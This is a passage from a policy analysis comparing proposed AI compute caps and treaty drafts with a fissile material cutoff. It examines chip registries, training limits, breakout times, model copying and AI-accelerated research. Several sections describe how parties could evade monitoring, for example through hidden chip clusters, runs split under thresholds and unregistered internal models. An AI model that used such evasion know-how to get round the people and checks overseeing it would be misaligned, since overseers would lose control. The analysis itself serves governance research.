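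India's reactor-grade plutonium would be easier to bring into a treaty than stocks in general. It is not in warheads, so its form should not reveal a weapon design, and inspectors could compare the reactors' operating history with the spent fuel still in storage. They would also need the records of the reprocessing plants, which India has kept closed to the IAEA. Without those records, India could hold 11 tonnes and declare 8, which is well within the present range of estimates, and the undeclared 3 tonnes would be enough for 375 warheads.

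## What proposed AI compute caps leave in place

People use the term "compute cap" for at least three different limits, and each would leave a different stock untouched.

The most familiar proposed cap limits how much compute, measured in FLOP, developers can use in a single training run. They would keep their finished models and their chips, which they could use for smaller training runs or to run existing models. Because the limit applies to each run separately, a company with a million chips could train many permitted models at once while a company with a thousand trained one.

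A limit on chip production is the closest counterpart to a fissile material cutoff. Owners would keep the chips they had and could still train larger models than before by running those chips for longer.

A limit on how many chips a party may hold would apply to existing stocks. The largest owners would have to sell, switch off or destroy any chips above the limit, much as Pakistan wants India to reduce its unused fissile material. But the limit would not remove existing models, which an owner with fewer chips could keep running for fewer users.

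Most proposals would monitor the stock of chips rather than shrink it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would keep a registry of where chips are, but only two would limit chip production, and the measures do not include a ceiling on what each party may own.

A newer proposal would limit how much computing power AI companies use to make their models more capable (Westover and Sheffield, 2026, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). Companies would keep all their hardware and could use the remaining computing power for other purposes, such as safety research. The limit depends on a definition of capabilities research that companies cannot avoid by relabelling their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss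 some actual capabilities research.

### Training limits in the fullest draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades. Its training rules depend on the size of the run and the age of the model.

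| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| New training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Running an older model | Allowed, under monitoring on any large group of chips |

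The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The main limit is lower than what developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a legal run about 15 months later. To prevent this, the draft would also ban research into more efficient training methods and chips. If that ban worked, nobody could lawfully train a model as capable as R1 from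 scratch, but everyone who had a copy of R1 could keep using it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 as precedents for a limit below the existing maximum. The comparison holds only in part, because their proposal would not make anyone delete a model. Under the treaties, the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships to get under their limit, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

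### Models already above the limit

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. The number must be higher now, since developers have kept training large models.

The draft leaves these models in use because developers have published the weights of many of them, so governments could not stop people from running copies. Substantially changing a model takes a lot of computing, which governments could prevent, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. For R1, the limit would allow further training equal to about 2.5 percent of the computing already spent on it.

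The draft counts any training of a model created before the agreement as further training, so a developer could not avoid the lower limit by presenting a continued run as a new one. But the limit applies to each run, not to the total, so a developer might try to continue training a model through several runs, each just under 10²³ FLOP. Every run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse.

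A developer that has kept a model's weights private could delete them or lock them away while inspectors watched, so the argument from published weights does not apply. The case for leaving such models in use rests instead on two points from Scher and colleagues. They want people to keep the benefits of existing services such as ChatGPT, and in August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer.

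That second judgement may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, or can do much of the work of AI development, an agreement would need to control the use of models as well as their training. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described AI as "already accelerating scientific discovery". Speeding up science in general is different from automating AI research, but it makes exempting every existing model harder to justify than it was in 2025.

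The exemption covers unreleased models too, because the draft does not distinguish between models the public can use and models a company keeps for its own staff. A developer that finished a very large model the week before the agreement took effect could use it internally for years. Other parties might not know it existed, because the articles require a register of chips but not of models. The technical body could demand tests only of models trained, or trained further, under the new rules.

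Other provisions might reveal a hidden model. The technical body could require data centres to declare what their chips were running. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a step-by-step path in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems before accepting any limits. Under the draft's one absolute rule, no party may deploy superintelligence, regardless of when it was trained. But the draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a model could be far more capable than every public one and still be legal to use.

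### Chips stay with their owners

The draft is much stricter about hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, which would make it harder to hide chips by writing them off as scrap.

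The proposed caps don't require a change of ownership. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed and use low-precision arithmetic, which is faster. Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered group could easily carry out a small legal run but would need a very long time for a banned one. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same threshold and describes it as twice the level that the accompanying book calls clearly safe.

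At the same efficiency per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. An agreement that left such data centres uninspected could not enforce its limit on training. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new production would not be enough, even if new chips soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

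Small groups of chips would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to locate. For small groups, governments would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and whistleblowers.

Inspectors would then need to distinguish training new models from running old ones. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running a model does, so connecting the chips with slow network cables would effectively prevent training while still allowing models to run. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat some of the declared work to check that it gave the same result. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would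 have to switch the chips off.

The agreement is therefore only partly a production cutoff. It comes close to one for large models, since it bans new ones and lets people use existing ones. It does almost the reverse for chips, letting factories keep producing them while inspectors monitor the installed stock. Scher and colleagues compare this to IAEA safeguards. India would face much the same terms for its reactor-grade plutonium if it declared the material civilian under Pakistan's proposed treaty.

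Owners would keep their chips only under certain conditions, however. The executive council could make a country that broke the rules surrender hardware. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable every group of chips above the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The draft therefore limits the size of each group of chips that a departing country can keep, but it sets no ceiling on the total held by members in good standing. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that never joined.

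Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying the chips. This would greatly lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandoned the agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. They estimate that a country starting without chips or the industry to make them might need a decade or more. They concluded that, if monitoring works, the longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing every useful service that runs on AI chips.

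### New chips under watch

Chip production could continue only where inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors of the kind used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

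The draft would also let the executive council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but it does not set a number or divide the permitted output between countries. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", and would stop countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement. Sales between members would normally go ahead, so the new chips would go mainly to whoever could pay for them.

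A full cutoff, banning all new AI chips, is proposed only as a fallback in case inspectors could not track production or prevent smuggling. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so the allowance for replacements may affect today's owners more than the ceiling on growth does.

### Older, looser and newer proposals

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a much simpler treaty in 2023. Its main provision banned developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing. Because that provision covered only development, it would not by itself affect a finished model, released or not. Governments would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft did not define "large". A related policy paper would have let a single multinational consortium exceed the limit, but the treaty text did not include this exemption.

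Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes firmer control over chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, its measures include official approval before training, licences, a registry of chip locations and tracking of new production, but no limit on how many chips factories may make. Approval before training would not affect models that already exist. Aguirre also wants kill switches, which could shut down the chips running such a model, whether or not its developer had released it. The weights would survive and could still be run on chips without a switch.

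The newest proposal would limit capability directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies would stop until they had the safeguards, but nobody can hold them to that unless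 the limits are specified and someone checks compliance.

Without a number, it is also impossible to say which existing models would be over the limit. If the companies set the first limit above the best model any of them had, including unreleased ones, it would affect no existing model. If they set it lower, they would have to decide what to do about models that had already passed it. Neither of Altman and Brockman's principles covers that case, because both concern further progress.

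OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that perplexity describes a model after only the first stage of its training. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

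A limit on perplexity would cover an unreleased model as soon as its developer had finished the first stage of training, since the score doesn't depend on release. But it would let developers keep strengthening an existing model through reinforcement learning, which the 10²³ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict. The original proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, combined perplexity with other measurements, which might cover improvements from reinforcement learning.

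### Who owns the installed chips

The best public figures on ownership come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could identify individually | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.36 | 17% |

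Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips. If each chip counts once, regardless of its speed, China's share of the world's AI computing power is probably below 6 percent, because American export controls have restricted sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese buyers. If the figures are in H100-equivalents, they already account for differences in power, and China's share of computing power is 6 percent.

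The Chinese figure may also be incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten write that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and some of those could be in China, including smuggled chips. If every chip in the last row were Chinese, China's share would be about 22 percent. The true figure must be lower, because that row includes known smaller companies as well as unidentified owners. A count of owners also misses rented computing, because chips that a Chinese developer rents from a foreign company still belong to that company.

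Epoch AI could name the owners of more than three quarters of the chips, but it has located data centres containing only about 15 percent of them, or roughly 3 million. It was looking only for large, visible sites, so governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies should be able to find more.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would register the chips located within its jurisdiction. An American company's data centre in the Gulf would therefore appear on the host country's register. This makes Epoch AI's ownership figures only a rough guide to how much of the installed stock each government would have to declare.

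## How far AI chips and models behave like fissile stocks

Pakistan's objection depends on three properties of fissile material: it lasts longer than any treaty, a rival cannot copy it, and under a cutoff nobody can lawfully make more of it for weapons. Chips lack the first property because they wear out. Models last, but people can copy them, and most proposed caps would let developers keep training new ones up to a limit.

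### Ten years of wear

A country with a tonne of plutonium-239 when a cutoff began would lose about 300 grams of it to decay over ten years. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips typically last only a few years, but this must be partly because owners replace working chips with faster ones. A total ban on production would remove the reason to upgrade, so owners would probably run their old chips until they broke.

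The example below therefore assumes that owners lose 20 percent of their remaining chips a year, which gives an average life of five years, or 10 percent if they keep chips running longer. The leader starts with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and the follower with 100,000. In the first row, included for comparison, they start with 1,000 and 100 kilograms of plutonium-239.

| Rule | Leader after ten years | Follower after ten years | Absolute lead |
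|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile cutoff | 999.7 kg | 99.97 kg | 899.7 kg |
| Total ban on chips, 10% lost a year | 349,000 | 35,000 | 314,000 |
| Total ban on chips, 20% lost a year | 107,000 | 11,000 | 97,000 |
| Owners may replace each lost chip | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |

Under a total ban, the leader's margin in chips shrinks by 65 to 89 percent in a decade. Allowing replacement preserves the whole margin, so the milder rule does more to lock in the hardware lead. But the ratio stays at ten to one in every row because both sides lose chips at the same rate, so a follower that cares about its relative position gains nothing by waiting.

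The result also depends on how the replacement rule counts chips. If owners could swap each old chip for one twice as fast, the leader would end with 2,000,000 H100-equivalents and the follower with 200,000, doubling the gap between them. The production limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't reserve replacements for the owners of worn-out chips, so a rich buyer could increase its share of the total as old chips failed.

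Scher and colleagues would require both the United States and China to approve sales of chip-making equipment between members, but not sales of chips. Their reason is that a shipment of chips affects a country's capacity for a few years, while a factory could supply it for many. Either government could refuse, so the United States could keep China from buying the machines it needs to replace its own chips. China has an emerging supply chain, but Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. A country that depended on imports could rely on its existing chips much less than India can rely on its plutonium.

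Whether a freeze on hardware would hurt the side that is behind depends, as with India and Pakistan, on which side is adding more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's. It cites projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. In either case, a production ban would stop the absolute gap from growing. Without a ban, the ratio would stay about the same if smuggling continued and widen if it stopped. China would have Pakistan's complaint about hardware only if it were adding chips faster than these projections suggest, which could happen if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. By the same account, such sales would cut the American advantage to about two to one. The absolute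 gap would still grow, but the ratio would shrink quickly, and a ban would stop it from shrinking.

### Copying a model

Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the owner's version intact, and the copy works as well as the original. A lead in models can therefore disappear in a day, without the follower training a model of its own.

This has already happened with models that developers chose to release. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and both took more compute to train than Scher and colleagues propose to allow for new training runs. Under their draft, a country that had never trained a large model would start with better models than it could lawfully train with the same methods, whereas a fissile cutoff would give a country without fissile material no stock to start with.

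According to Astral Codex Ten, most AI advances by the United States or China soon diffuse to the other country or get stolen, which is one reason neither has a lasting advantage in efficiency. That describes the industry as a whole and may not hold for a particular secret model under heavy guard. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. The better such protection works, the more a secret model resembles a store of plutonium, because only its owner can use it. Security that keeps dangerous models away from criminals therefore also preserves the leader's advantage over a treaty partner.

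A follower can also imitate a model it cannot steal. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. The copy is usually imperfect, and the method doesn't work on a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. Distillation also requires a training run, so under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the leader's inspectors could block a large attempt to imitate its models, though not one that uses less than 10²² FLOP.

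Copying a model's weights does not give the other side the chips to run it. If both sides hold the same weights but the leader has ten times as many chips, the leader can run about ten times as many copies, or serve ten times as many users. The remaining gap is in chips, and the rules on production determine whether it shrinks as chips wear out or persists.

### Rising to the cap

A fissile cutoff ends everyone's production for weapons, whereas a cap on the size of training runs lets those below the cap train larger models until they reach it. Scher and colleagues assume that chips do low-precision (FP8) arithmetic at 50 percent of their maximum rate. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. They would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16. Many governments and medium-sized companies could afford that, though inspectors would have to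 approve the run. A developer might not need to buy the chips, because the draft would let outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries unless the members decided to stop them.

Without an exemption, the largest company in the world could not lawfully train a bigger new model than the owner of those 1,000 chips could. Scher and colleagues accept this and list it among the drawbacks of their plan, which "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is almost the reverse of Pakistan's complaint, because here the leader gives up its advantage.

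The concession covers only the size of new models, not their number. A million H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 17 minutes, or about 85 runs a day, while 1,000 H100s would take 12 days to complete one. More runs allow more experiments and more specialised models. In practice, inspectors must examine the code and data for each run, which would slow the leader down long before its supply of chips did.

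The leader would also keep its older models. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement would have used 100 times as much compute as the agreement allowed for any new one. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a new model trained at the cap would match the old one after a little over four years. If the ban on research into better methods that Scher and colleagues propose worked, new models would never catch up. The leader could then have the best model in the world to itself for as long as the agreement lasted, unless somebody stole or released it.

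### Breakout

The leader's other advantage would appear if the agreement collapsed. The next table shows how long groups of H100s would need for training runs of different sizes, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 234 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |

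These are minimum times, because a million chips would rarely work together at half their maximum speed and developers spend months preparing data and testing designs before a large run. If inspectors had required slow connections between chips, the owner would also have to rewire the data centre first. The ratio between the parties' times is more reliable than the times themselves. A party with 20 times the chips needs about a twentieth of the time, and the difference grows with the size of the run, from 22 days for 10²⁶ FLOP to 222 days for 10²⁷. Nobody knows which run, if any, would produce superintelligence, so nobody can say how large the leader's head start would be.

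A total ban on new chips would lengthen these times. In the ten-year example, with 20 percent of chips failing each year, the leader's time for 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 1.2 days to 11, and the follower's from 12 days to 109. The leader's head start would grow from about 10 days to 98, even though its lead in chips had shrunk by almost nine tenths. The follower would have 11 days to react instead of about one, but it would be further from finishing a run of its own.

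Unlike plutonium, a chip is also a means of production. Under a fissile cutoff, India and Pakistan would keep their material, but the reactors that make weapon plutonium would close or come under inspection. Under a cap on training, the chips that train models would keep running on other work. A closer nuclear equivalent would be a treaty that let every country keep enriching uranium for reactor fuel under inspection. If a cutoff failed, India could start converting its reactor-grade reserve, but the amount of material would be fixed at first, whereas an AI leader freed from a cap could start training a new model within hours.

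Scher and colleagues hope to offset this by gathering chips into a limited number of declared sites that other governments could monitor and, as a last resort, disable. That would deter the leader only if the other side could act within the breakout time, and the protection is weakest against the party with the most chips.

### Progress without more computing

A cap on computing preserves the ranking of AI developers only if that ranking depends on computing. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan argued in December 2026 that it increasingly does not. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said on the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated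 Claude's training compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Kaplan's best numbers concern reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) gives scores on Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well after the first stage of training, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. These scores are strong evidence against a limit based on the first stage alone, but weaker evidence against a cap on FLOP, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would count.

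The effect on rankings is easier to see with a simple formula. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's capability in terms of "effective compute", the product of the computing used to train it and a multiplier for the quality of the methods:

effective compute = training compute × method multiplier.

If a cap holds everyone's training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, developers differ only in how efficiently their methods use it. Suppose the leader's methods are initially ten times as efficient as the follower's. If the leader then improves them threefold a year and the follower fourfold, the follower overtakes after eight years. If the rates are reversed, the leader's advantage grows to 100 times in the same period. The cap would not keep the gap constant in either case. Methods also spread as people change jobs and publish papers, so the follower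 could catch up sooner than its own research would allow.

Without limits on research, the cap would weaken. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest group of chips inspectors need to watch would shrink by a factor of three each year. Their threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to a fifteenth of a single H100 after five years, which would cover ordinary consumer computers. A single invention can exceed the average yearly gain. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as violations need less computing, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Inspectors could still watch declared data centres and the few factories that make AI chips.

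In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored computing might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covered most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest could have used more, and that the danger depends on how much computing the worrying capabilities require. Nesov's caution is reasonable, since even 10²⁶ FLOP is 100 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and 1,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure is a bigger problem for rules that begin at 10²⁶. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June, though the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and that the change might therefore affect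 it more.

Better methods may also depend on large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵. A cap at 10²⁴ would then make some discoveries less valuable, and the leader's older models, trained above the cap, would be harder to match than the threefold annual trend implies.

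Small-scale experiments do show slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. That is well below the threefold trend, but the experiments covered only the first stage of training, at a scale 100,000 times smaller than the proposed cap.

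A research ban that covered only algorithms would miss data, the larger source of improvement. The draft by Scher and colleagues also regulates the selection and generation of training data. It would allow only approved techniques in any run above 10²² FLOP, so a company with a secret method would have to show it to American and Chinese inspectors or stop using it in those runs. The ban would stop the world's knowledge from growing, but it could also spread the leader's private knowledge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this by listing leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks.

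Enforcing the ban on research would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to keep track of them. Their estimate doesn't include AI systems that can do the work.

### Models that do research

A model that can improve training methods helps to make its successors, whereas plutonium in a warhead does not make more plutonium. If a cap leaves such a model in use, its owner keeps that capacity. The nearest nuclear equivalent is India's breeder reactor. In the formula for India and Pakistan, the gap stays constant if both sides obey a cutoff, but the gap between two AI developers whose existing models do research could keep growing even if both obey a cap on training.

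The best evidence that models already do this comes from Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal test results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

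That result is quite uncertain. Lorica gives 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Radar Digital reports that METR found the first-stage measure at OpenAI had been improving four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

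Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Methods are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Each step rests on a rough assumption, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, so the agreement between the two numbers supports the estimate only mildly.

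Others attribute less of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing for their experiments. Counting that increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got a one-off gain from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, as OpenAI had about a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

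If nostalgebraist is right, the episode shows how quickly a rival can copy a method, and existing models have not yet begun to compound the leader's advantage. METR's explanation deserves more weight because it had more data, including unpublished internal results. Either way, it is fairly clear that models are moving toward automating AI research. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra adds that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

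A model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, allows a rough estimate of what this means for a leader with more chips. It makes the speed of progress in methods proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

Suppose AI does nearly all the research, both sides have equally good models, and the leader has ten times as many chips. The leader can then run ten times as many AI researchers and give them ten times as much computing for experiments, so its methods improve ten times as fast. A rule that gave both sides the same computing for experiments but let them run existing models freely would cut that advantage to about 3.5 times (10^0.55). Tadepalli favours limits on research computing for a similar reason. The work humans still do and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would reduce both figures.

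Faster research would also shorten the time the training cap stays effective. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match an older run of 10²⁶ after about 4.2 years. If they improved two to three times as fast as that, as Cotra infers for Anthropic, it would take between 1.4 and 2.1 years. The leader would probably reach that point first, because it would have the most AI researchers.

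A follower would still have to compare this with having no agreement. Without one, the leader could use the same AI researchers and train models of any size with what they discovered. The cap would slow the leader even if the gap kept growing, so signing would leave the follower worse off only if it would otherwise have been catching up. The follower has a stronger case for refusing if the leader has a secret model that does research far better than anything the follower can copy, because the cap would stop the follower from training an equivalent while the leader kept using its own.

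Faisal reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The delay would give people time to study the model and rivals time to catch up. It would not restrict models that companies already use for research, and the leader could use the new model for research after the wait.

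### Effects on the objection

The last column of the table assumes that the limit leaves existing stocks with their owners.

| Property | Fissile material | Chips | Models | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | Almost no loss in ten years | Most wear out within about a decade | Weights last, but need working chips | Weaker for chips under a total ban, though the ratio stays the same; full strength if owners may replace them |
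| Copying | Impossible | Impossible, though owners can rent them out | Easy once someone releases or steals the weights; imitation is partial | Much weaker for models, except those that stay secret |
| Catching up under the limit | No new material for weapons | Depends on who gets new chips | Anyone may train up to the cap | Weaker, because the leader gives up its advantage in new training |
| Breakout | Owner can turn reserves into warheads | Owner can start a banned run within hours or days | Owner can resume training an old model | Stronger for the party with fewer chips |
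| Better methods | Can reduce the material needed per warhead | Make each chip worth more | Let a capped run match older, larger ones | No fixed ranking without research limits; a working ban on research restores one |
| Producing more of itself | Only in a reactor, over years | Chips train models and test ideas | Some already speed up AI research | Stronger, because the gap can grow under the cap |

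## Who could object to an AI cap, and what terms could answer them

China, companies behind the leaders, and countries with few AI chips could each complain that a cap would lock in someone else's lead. Some of them came close to saying so in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the idea the same weekend. The essay asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). No government had adopted the plan.

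### What China has said

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. The essay proposed trying to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development, according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China would therefore have slowed down along with the United States, the leader in AI, while being kept from buying its chips.

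Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day Guo said that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". None of these statements mentioned existing chips or models.

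Scholars quoted in the state press came closer to Pakistan's argument. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the front-runners wanted "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". But Zhang meant the power to write the industry's rules, whereas Pakistan objects to the fissile material its rival already owns.

In December, senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown for a different reason. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would still accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could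 threaten human survival but had not called for a slowdown, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

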